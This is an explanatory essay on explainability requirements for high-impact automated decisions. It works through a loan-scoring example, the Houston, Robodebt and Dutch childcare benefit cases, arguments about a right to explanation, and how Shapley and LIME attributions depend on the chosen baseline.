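# Explainability as a Governance Requirement for High-Impact Automated Decisions

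## From data to decision, and who needs an explanation

An explainability requirement means that someone must be able to say why an automated decision produced a particular result, in terms the person asking can understand and use. It applies mainly to high-impact decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as whether they get a loan, a job, a welfare benefit, a home or medical care. Banks, employers and public agencies now use software to make part or all of many such decisions, and a growing body of law requires them to account for the results. But "explanation" can mean several things, and an organisation can in good faith supply one kind when the person asking needed another.

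Software often does only part of the work of making a decision. *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, a comparison of five jurisdictions by the British legal charity Public Law Project, separates full automation from decision support. A system that assesses and approves a driving-licence application with nobody involved is fully automated, while a risk score that a parole officer reads before deciding is decision support. The difference matters in law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps its stricter rules for solely automated decisions, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. Canada's federal rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

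Nearly every case involves three parties. The developer, called the provider in EU law, builds the system. The deployer uses it to make or support decisions, and the affected person is the one the decision is about. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both developer and deployer. If it buys the software instead, it is only the deployer, but it cannot pass the responsibility on to the seller. In its guidance *Policies and procedures*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, treats the buyer as the controller of the decisions and expects it to make sure that the vendor has taken the necessary steps.

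### A loan application, step by step

In this invented example, a lender receives an application for credit. The lender's source data are the applicant's payslips and a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. Software turns these records into features, the prepared inputs that a model takes: an annual income of €30,000, a credit utilisation of 60% (the share of available credit already in use) and a credit history of 4 years. By this point, people have already decided whether income means income before or after tax, and which day's card balances count towards the 60%.

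The model is a formula that turns the features into a score. A real developer would estimate its weights from the records of past borrowers. Here it reads:

z = 0.04 × income (thousand euros) − 0.05 × credit utilisation (%) + 0.2 × years of credit history

The score z is the log-odds of repayment: the natural logarithm of the chance that the borrower repays divided by the chance that the borrower does not. A score of 0 means even chances, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any score back into a probability. For this applicant,

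z = 0.04 × 30 − 0.05 × 60 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 − 3.0 + 0.8 = −1

which corresponds to a probability of repayment of about 27%.

The lender approves an application only if z is at least 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%. This threshold is separate from the model. Someone at the lender chose it by weighing lost business against unpaid loans, and a lender more willing to take risks could approve an application with the same score of −1.

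Besides the score and the threshold, the organisation applies business rules, which are conditions it sets itself, such as refusing anyone under 18 whatever the score or sending very large loans to a senior officer. A loan officer may then check the file and confirm or overrule the result. The applicant learns of the outcome, here a refusal, from a notice sent as a letter or message. The applicant usually sees only the form at the start and the notice at the end.

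This model is unusually easy to understand because it has only three inputs and combines them in a sum. Many models in use take far more inputs and combine them in ways that nobody can understand by inspecting the model. For these models, developers use post hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model produces its output.

Cobbe and colleagues define the process even more broadly. They work from English administrative law, under which courts review an official decision as a process that begins before the decision and continues through to its effects. They divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in assumptions that people made around it. In the loan case, if the developer had fitted the formula to mortgage borrowers with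 long credit histories, and the lender then used it for first-time car loans, the score would mean little even though it was calculated correctly. The fault would lie in a departure from the intended use, meaning the purpose, population and conditions for which a developer says a system is fit.

### Three questions about one refusal

An applicant who asks "why?" about this refusal could mean any of three things.

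The applicant may want to know which inputs moved the score. A feature attribution shows this by dividing the model's output among its inputs, and here it would point to utilisation, the −3.0 in the sum. The applicant may instead want a justification, meaning grounds on which the refusal is acceptable. The lender might argue that people who already use most of their credit fall behind more often, and that a loan with poor prospects of repayment also harms the borrower. Or the applicant may want to know how the outcome came about. This requires traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back through records to the data, model version, rules and people that produced it. Here, the records would need to show which bureau file was used and from which day, who set the threshold, and whether a loan officer opened the file.

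A good answer to any one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Suppose the bureau had counted a debt that the applicant had already paid off, so the 60% utilisation figure was wrong. The attribution would still be accurate, because utilisation did lower the score, but it would not reveal the error, which someone could find only by checking the file. If the file was right and the lender could produce every record in order, the applicant would know exactly what had happened but still have no reason why a point of utilisation should lower the score by 0.05, or why the threshold should be 73%. Even a sound argument about heavy borrowers would be irrelevant to this refusal if a business rule about postcodes had stopped the application before anyone looked at the score. That explanation would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the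 outcome.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tests a system that rates candidates in automated job interviews and supports its ratings with excerpts from their answers. A fixed procedure checks that each excerpt really appears in the answers. Only six of 648 ratings came out as unverifiable or as mere context, and the check reduced disagreements with the reference ratings from nine to eight. With so few disagreements to begin with, the check had little room to show an effect, so the figures alone are weak evidence. The stronger argument is that a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, ambiguous or too limited to support the rating.

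*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring and cites European guidelines that call for both the categories of data in use and the organisation's reasons for considering them pertinent. No attribution can supply those reasons. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sorts explanations by four functions. Factual explanations identify the inputs and procedures that influenced the outcome, normative ones defend the standards, actionable ones give a path to correction or review, and institutional ones name who approved the judgement and who supervises it. On this account, having one type does not supply the others. However, the factual type combines inputs and procedures, and the bureau's mistaken debt is a good argument for separating them.

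Official vocabularies cut the subject up in other ways, and they are easy to misread. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency that is now under revision, assigns "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. NIST's "why" concerns what an output means to its user, and a lender could satisfy it without giving any ground for its 73%. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation. A data explanation covers what data went into the decision and from where, and a responsibility explanation covers who answers for each stage and whom to contact for a human review. Its rationale explanation, meanwhile, takes in both the features that counted most and the reasons in plain language, so a deployer could fill in the features, leave the reasons thin and believe the job done. (The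 other three types deal with fairness, safety and performance, and impact.)

One notice can cover all three questions. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required federal departments to give such a notice when they refused someone a benefit or service, except in the lowest-impact class of decisions. The department had to explain in plain language what role the system played, which data it used and where they came from, what criteria and operations it applied, and what output it produced. Separately, the notice had to justify the decision and give the principal factors behind it. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make systems more transparent, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

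Departments also had to publish impact assessments describing these elements, but Public Law Project found only 21 assessments on the government's portal in May 2024. An independent register listed 303 systems that Canadian public authorities were using, were piloting or had used, nearly all of them federal.

### Who asks, and for what

What counts as a useful answer depends on who is asking and what they mean to do with it.

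| Who asks | What they need to do | A question about the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Judge whether the refusal is wrong, then challenge it or prepare a new application | Is the 60% correct, and why does it weigh so much? |
| Caseworker (here a loan officer) | Decide when to rely on the score and when to overrule it | Does this file contain anything the model leaves out? |
| Deployer | Check that the system serves its purpose within the law and at a sensible cost | Do the refusals match our lending policy? |
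| Developer | Find and fix faults in the model | Do the weights still fit recent borrowers? |
| Auditor or regulator | Test the whole process against the rules, over many cases | Does the lender refuse some groups more often, and on what ground? |
| Court | Decide whether this decision was lawful | On what grounds did the lender act at the time? |

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), where XAI stands for explainable AI, derives a similar but shorter list from a review of legal requirements. It also describes two possible roles for a caseworker. A human "in the loop" validates every output before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can stop it. Someone on the loop therefore finds patterns across cases more useful than an explanation of each one.

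Affected people have two different aims, recourse and contestability, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) names both. Recourse means accepting a decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one later, as when the applicant pays down a card and applies again. Contestability is the ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it reversed, as when the applicant proves that the 60% was a mistake. Advice on what to change assumes the refusal was correct, so it does little for someone who wants to contest it.

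Deployers and affected people may want to know about different properties of a system. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), a deployer might look to an explanation to learn whether the system can inform staff decisions and reduce costs, while an affected person might want to learn whether it discriminates against certain groups. The loan formula contains no variable for ethnicity or nationality, but it could still discriminate because recent immigrants, for example, tend to have short credit histories.

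Interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that the main users of explanations of single outputs were machine-learning engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release. *Information That Matters* (2024) concluded that explanations still rarely met the needs of the people affected by decisions. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that explaining the model better would meet those needs. They argue that most people care about the purpose and outcome of the whole process, and that it is unclear why people should have to evaluate a model they often have little choice but to accept.

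Regulators and auditors tend to want more, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that they often require rigorous documentation of compliance with legal, ethical and business standards. The same file won't suit everyone, since forty pages of validation statistics would help an auditor but overwhelm the applicant. Too much information, or information in the wrong form, can hide a process as effectively as secrecy does. Cobbe and colleagues call this "strategic opacity" when an organisation does it on purpose and "inadvertent opacity" when it simply failed to consider the reader.

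### Owing an account

Unlike a curious customer, a regulator or a court can make the lender answer for its decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences.

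In the loan case, the lender is the actor. For Bovens, an actor is a person or an organisation, so the lender cannot have the model answer in its place. The forum may be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. Usually, the lender first informs the forum about what it did, the forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally the forum passes judgement. Consequences range from fines and civil remedies to bad publicity. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but still secure redress.

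Publication alone does not meet this definition. A lender could post its formula, weights and threshold on its website, and Bovens would count that only as transparency, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. An applicant who receives a full explanation but has no forum to take it to is not much better off. The definition also requires the actor to both explain and justify its conduct, and a list of the inputs that moved the score would meet at most the first requirement.

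Accountability in this sense comes after the decision. The forum may take up the refusal months later, when the loan officer has moved on and the developer has replaced the model, so it depends on what the lender kept. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often the step between: which rule someone applied, to what material, and with what limits. Brandes's cases are dataset labels, image releases and registry entries, but a lender can lose the same step. A decision record is the stored account of one decision, covering facts, rule, authority, limits and route of challenge. For the refused applicant, it would hold the 30, the 60 and the 4 with their sources, the version of the formula, the threshold of 1 and who had the authority to set it, what the refusal does and does not establish about the applicant, and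 where to send an objection.

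## Why accountability and challenge depend on explanation

A decision record helps a refused applicant only if the applicant, or a forum reviewing the refusal, can see what it contains. Public bodies in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands have made high-impact decisions without letting people see this information, and courts and official inquiries have since examined the results. Secrecy was the main fault in the US case, in Houston, while in Australia and the Netherlands the rules themselves were bad and the lack of explanation made them harder to challenge.

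### Houston: scores that teachers could not check

In 2011 the Houston school district in Texas began to rate its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The district deployed the system, and its developer, the software company SAS, calculated the scores. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index with five bands, the lowest for values below −2. Teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 got different ratings, though an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them.

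In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It parted with 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of these teachers over the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

The teachers' union, with more than 6,100 members, and nine teachers sued. SAS treated its code and calculations as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which admitted that it never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. Finding a mistake would not have helped much either, because the district told teachers it could not correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's.

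The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them a fair hearing. Smith applied the same reasoning to the scores and allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go forward. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but in his view an agency that cannot reconcile a secret algorithm with fair procedure has to give up the policy. The district objected that a hearing officer was free to disregard the score, but Smith did not believe this, given the district's own targets for removing teachers. If true, it would have brought the case closer to *State v. Loomis*, where a Wisconsin court accepted a risk score as one non-decisive factor in sentencing.

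Smith distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data and whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers lost on the second point. They argued that the scores were biased and unstable, but the constitutional test of rationality is loose enough to let governments use "blunt tools". On the first point, the court objected to the opacity itself, although the opinion names no teacher whose score SAS got wrong. Without the data, no teacher could have proved such an error.

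The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the method and to pay US$237,000 of the union's legal fees, as American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had already ended its contract with SAS the year before. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

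### Robodebt: a simple formula and a reversed burden of proof

Australia's government ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Understanding its calculation did not require access to trade secrets. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

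Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Peter Whiteford, an expert adviser to the later Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Many recipients did not have stable earnings, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

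Until Robodebt, compliance officers examined a recipient's file and could ask employers for information before deciding whether a debt existed. According to the Royal Commission's account, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department instead treated the tax data as the primary source and left recipients to supply the details. The income figure they received was for a period that might not match the time they had worked. Witnesses told a Senate committee that the debt letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and that staff could not explain it when people rang. One recipient, Ms Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019 to have her debt wiped. She told the Royal Commission that she still did not know how or why the department had raised it (The New Daily, 2023).

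The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged income. By then it had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Recipients shared about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the court set that settlement aside. Beach (2026) approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, calling the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The new settlement adds A$475 million in compensation, and Services Australia expects the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

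The bad rule was the main cause of the harm, and a better letter would not have made these debts lawful. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The poor letters probably kept many other people from successfully challenging their debts. A letter that said "we divided your yearly pay by 26" would have let recipients see that old payslips could answer the claim, whereas people told only that they had a debt had to guess what to disprove.

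### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, and the tax office checks their entitlement later. For years, if the office found an error such as a missing signature or a partly unpaid parental contribution, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year, although the parents had already spent it on childcare. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that no law expressly required this "all or nothing" approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the office could set a lower allowance and should assess each case on its merits, but described the strict reading of the law as "arguable". The office chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it until October 2019.

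The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childcare provider it suspected of fraud. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, meaning that perhaps a fifth of the parents had done nothing wrong, but the inquiry found no data behind that ratio. If the office judged that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the full debt in 24 monthly instalments. One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as they fell behind, and their two daughters went into care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

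Parents who wanted to defend themselves often could not find out what they had to respond to. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when they asked which information was false or which document was missing, they often got no answer. Officials communicated decisions unclearly and handled objections slowly, and no one independent of the first assessor reviewed the objections.

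From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to help choose which childcare benefit applications officials would check by hand. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model. The tax office trained it on correct and incorrect applications, and it gave each new one a score between 0 and 1 based on several dozen indicators. A high score could delay payment and lead to a demand for documents, but the caseworker who received the file could not see which indicators had produced the score. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the authority judged its use discriminatory. The authority could confirm that use only from March 2016 to October 2018, because the tax office had not documented how it trained the model before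 then. In 2017 the office had told the authority that nationality played no part in selecting people for checks, a statement its benefits director corrected two years later. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). A further fine of €3.7 million followed for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

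Official inquiries into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal found that its causes went beyond a black-box algorithm. The 2020 inquiry did not examine the risk profiles, which were outside its remit, but it still called the result an unprecedented injustice because of the rules, the group action and the courts' deference. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed parliament, government and the courts, and concluded that unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse. A clear letter would have enabled some parents to send in the missing document, but others would only have learned that one missing signature had cost them a year's allowance, a decision the courts would have upheld until late 2019.

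Explanation mattered most for the parts of the process that nobody outside the office could see. Parents could not discover the nationality indicator from their own files, and even the regulator received a wrong answer at first.

The number of victims is still in dispute because of a disagreement over records. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people the government has compensated were not victims. Those people qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. A register of such letters existed, and the government's auditors found no reason to doubt it, but according to NRC's sources, ministers blocked its use because they feared seeming unjust again. The ministry replied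 that it could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

### What people need explanations for

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives three reasons for wanting explanations. One is respect for the person. People can understand reasons and respond to them, and an institution that exercises power over people without giving reasons treats them as items to sort. On this view, the Dutch tax office wronged even a parent whose allowance it was right to stop. The argument establishes that the institution owes the person some explanation, but not how detailed it should be.

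Explanations also enable people to act. A parent who knows which signature is missing can supply it, and a loan applicant who knows that credit utilisation counted heavily can check the bureau's figure or pay down a card. An explanation helps in this way only if it identifies something the person can change or disprove.

Finally, explanations let people scrutinize the basis of decisions. A rule can be based on a legal mistake, as Robodebt was, or on a statistical pattern that nobody would defend in public, and people can object only if they know what that basis is. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complex for a person to follow, from nonintuitive ones, which a person can follow without seeing why the patterns they use should matter. The loan formula is easy to follow, yet an applicant may still find it strange that four years of credit history add exactly 0.8.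 Describing the model won't settle that doubt, so Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why they built it as they did.

Vredenburgh (2022) ties these concerns together in *The Right to Explanation*. She argues that people have a serious interest in being able to represent their own interests and values within institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot easily leave, such as employers, banks and benefit offices. She calls this ability informed self-advocacy. It requires people to know the rules beforehand so they can plan around them, and to know afterwards how someone applied the rules so they can contest a mistake or hold the decision-maker to account. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a moral right to this knowledge if the institution can provide it without excessive burden.

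This argument applies equally to a benefit office that keeps its rules secret, whether or not it uses software. Publishing a formula may not be enough, because people need to know how it was applied to their own case to advocate for themselves. A right to self-advocacy may favour people with time, education and a lawyer, but that is a reason not to rely on explanation alone, rather than a reason to withhold it. Whether explanations lead to more successful appeals is an empirical question.

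### Whether accuracy is enough

London (2019), a bioethicist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine should care more about proven accuracy than about explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. They relied on careful tests of whether the treatment helped, whereas plausible explanations have often misled doctors. If a diagnostic system proves more reliable than its rivals in such tests, London sees no good reason to reject it just because nobody can explain how it works. On this view, a rule that favoured a less accurate but explainable system would harm patients.

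*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If a similar gap holds in real hospitals, a hospital that refused to use the system until someone could explain its inner workings would misdiagnose many more patients.

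But the same figures mean that the system was wrong in about one case in six on the hard set and one in five on the other, and nobody can tell from an average which cases those were. Suppose that nine in ten of a lender's refusals are correct. The lender can tell every refused applicant that the system is 90% accurate, including the tenth, who has proof that the debt on file no longer exists. Proven accuracy gives the lender a reason to trust the score at first, but no reason to ignore that proof, which is better evidence about the applicant's case than the average is. The court in the air traffic controllers' case reasoned similarly. Drug tests are routine and widely accepted, but the controllers were still entitled to check their own.

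London's argument also depends on a reliable measure of accuracy. The Microsoft study had one because each simulated case came with a correct diagnosis. Lenders don't have one for the applicants they refuse, because they can't observe whether those people would have repaid a loan. In Houston, the experts disagreed about what "effectiveness" was and whether test scores could measure it. And if a benefits office classes a missing signature as fraud, a model trained on its past cases may repeat that injustice even though it predicts the office's judgements very accurately.

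Accuracy also cannot make a rule legitimate. Robodebt's debts would still have been unlawful if it had divided every annual income by 26 without an arithmetic error. Patients and doctors usually both want a correct diagnosis and a cure, so a better success rate serves them both. But a lender and an applicant, or a tax office and a parent, may disagree about what the rule should be.

### Human reasons, and what the duty attaches to

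Human decision-makers are opaque too, as Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Nobody asks judges to describe the activity in their brains, and the reasons people give for their decisions may not be what actually moved them. We accept explanations from people in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that it would be a double standard to demand a deeper kind of transparency from software.

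This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of a model's internal workings. It does not excuse a deployer from giving reasons, because officials and judges often have to give them. Equal treatment may even require more documentation of software. Texas law lets a teacher facing dismissal cross-examine every adverse witness, but a teacher cannot cross-examine a score, so someone has to provide the information that questioning would have revealed. Scale also matters, because a harsh official affects one caseload, while the averaging rule affected some 433,000 people.

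In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher of technology Robbins (2019) argues that the demand for explanation should apply to decisions rather than to the models that make them. A decision may need an explanation because of its effects on someone, but much of what models do, such as sorting photographs, harms nobody and needs no explanation. When a decision does need one, a human must be able to check that it rests on acceptable considerations. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, Robbins asks why they shouldn't write them down as ordinary rules and do without machine learning.

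The objection is too hasty, because a lender may know that credit utilisation is a fair factor to consider and still need data to learn how much it should count. The point about decisions is more persuasive, and the Australian and Dutch cases support it, since so much went wrong in rules and letters outside any model. It also reduces the conflict with London, because a doctor can check a diagnosis against the patient's answers and test results without knowing how the system arrived at it.

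Even so, a duty to explain decisions often leads back to the model. When Houston proposed to dismiss a teacher for a low score, an honest explanation had to include how SAS had produced the score. The Dutch risk model is a harder case because it formally decided nothing and only picked out files for a caseworker. A duty to explain only final decisions could have left its nationality indicator hidden, even though the indicator exposed some parents to checks and delays that others escaped. European courts have since faced the similar question of whether a credit score is itself a decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

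## Measuring which inputs influenced an output

When a duty to explain a decision requires explaining a model's output, developers often respond with a feature attribution. For the refused loan, the score is a sum, so anyone can read off its terms: 1.2 for income, −3.0 for credit utilisation and 0.8 for credit history. These figures are relative to an applicant with no income, no card debt and no credit history, who would score 0. Relative to a more typical borrower, the same four-year credit history lowers the score.

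### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods divide a score among a model's inputs using the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to machine learning as SHAP, which is now a widely used software tool.

The calculation starts from a baseline, such as an average applicant, and switches the inputs one at a time to the values of the person in question. The change in the score at each switch counts as that input's contribution. If inputs interact, a contribution depends on the order of switching, so the method averages over every possible order. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

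φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values, so the last bracket is the change in output from adding i to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

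The lender's formula has no interactions, so the order in which the inputs are switched doesn't change the answer. Suppose it also subtracted 1 point from anyone with utilisation above 50% and a history under five years. The average applicant has 30% utilisation and a ten-year history, while the refused applicant has 60% and four years. The penalty would appear only once both inputs had switched from the average applicant's values to the refused applicant's, and the later of the two would receive all of it. Each input switches after the other in half of the orders, so its average share of the penalty is −0.5.

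Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, an absent input is assigned a contribution of zero, and an input's assigned contribution does not fall if someone changes the model so that the input adds more to the score. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every possible group of inputs, which means 8 groups for three inputs and more than a billion for thirty, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of groups.

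### What it means to remove an input

The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). The lender's model cannot run without a utilisation figure, so "removing" an input means replacing its value. A developer can substitute the value from one reference applicant, or substitute values from a sample of past applicants and average the results. Lundberg and Lee instead defined removal as averaging over people who share the values that remain. Removing utilisation from a file with a four-year history would then mean averaging over the utilisation of people with four-year histories.

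This last version is hard to calculate, so a common shortcut is to treat the inputs as unrelated. For a weighted sum like the lender's, an input's contribution is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean.

The choice of v(S) matters most when inputs are correlated. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a simple model, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, that used only three of its ten available inputs. Substitution from a baseline correctly gave the seven unused inputs zero attribution, but averaging over similar patients gave them a share of the prediction because they were correlated with the other inputs. A lender that had removed nationality from its model could thus produce an attribution in which nationality appeared to count. The paper concludes that the proof of uniqueness has little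 practical meaning, since it holds only after someone has chosen v(S).

Substitution can produce people who could not exist, such as someone with a card balance of €5,000, a limit of €10,000 and a utilisation of 20%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this by switching balance, limit and utilisation as one block, but an attribution to the block does not show which of the three fields a notice should name.

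### LIME's straight-line approximation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, examines how the model behaves close to one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model that a user can query. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs each one through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the formula g that minimises

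Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the real model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is a weight that shrinks with distance from the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for instance for using more than a few inputs. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee later showed that a particular choice of weights makes this kind of regression produce Shapley values, a method they called Kernel SHAP.

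LIME could recover the weights 0.04, −0.05 and 0.2 exactly from the lender's formula, because LIME fits a linear formula and the lender's is already linear. These weights are slopes, which show how far the score moves per unit of each input. Ranking them by size would put history first, but only because the lender counts it in years. In months, its weight would be below 0.02, the smallest of the three. To make slopes comparable, software can measure each input in units of its typical spread.

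Ribeiro and colleagues show how LIME can help a developer. A classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure will not carry over to other text.

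That developer needed only a clue to follow up, but a refused applicant needs a reliable statement about one decision. If the model curves sharply near the applicant's case, no straight line will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing the result to the user.

### The baseline as a governance decision

Anyone can check how the baseline changes the explanation of the refusal by multiplying each input's weight by its difference from the baseline. The figures in brackets are income in thousands of euros, utilisation in per cent and years of history.

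| Baseline | Its score | Income | Utilisation | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +1.2 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Average applicant (40, 30, 10) | 2.1 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Barely approved applicant (25, 40, 10) | 1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

In each row, the baseline's score and the contributions add up to the applicant's score of −1. The leading reason is utilisation when the baseline is the average applicant and history when it is the barely approved one, although the model, the file and the refusal are the same. Income raises the score in one of these comparisons and lowers it in the other. The baseline of zeros is the easiest to dismiss. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review, warns that it can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary.

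Of the other two baselines, the average applicant shows why this person scored below the typical customer, and the barely approved one shows why this person missed the threshold, which seems closer to what someone who has just been refused wants to know. But many people would score exactly 1. One example is an applicant with an income of €35,000, a utilisation of 20% and three years of history. Compared with that applicant, this person's contributions are −0.2, −2.0 and +0.2. Utilisation still has the largest effect, but the short history now counts in this person's favour.

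Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit data to measure how much the choice of comparison group affects the leading reason for a refusal. They took 400 refused applicants from each of five simulated populations and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random from everyone just above the cut-off or by picking those whom the model treated most like the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. The 32% is not an estimate for any real lender, but it suggests that a lender could put a great deal of work into improving its model without reducing the variation caused by the choice of comparison group, which was the larger source.

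One applicant, chosen as an example because the shift was unusually large, had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments added 1.87 to the shortfall and card use slightly reduced it. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so in that comparison late payments added only 0.61, and card use became the leading reason, adding 1.14.

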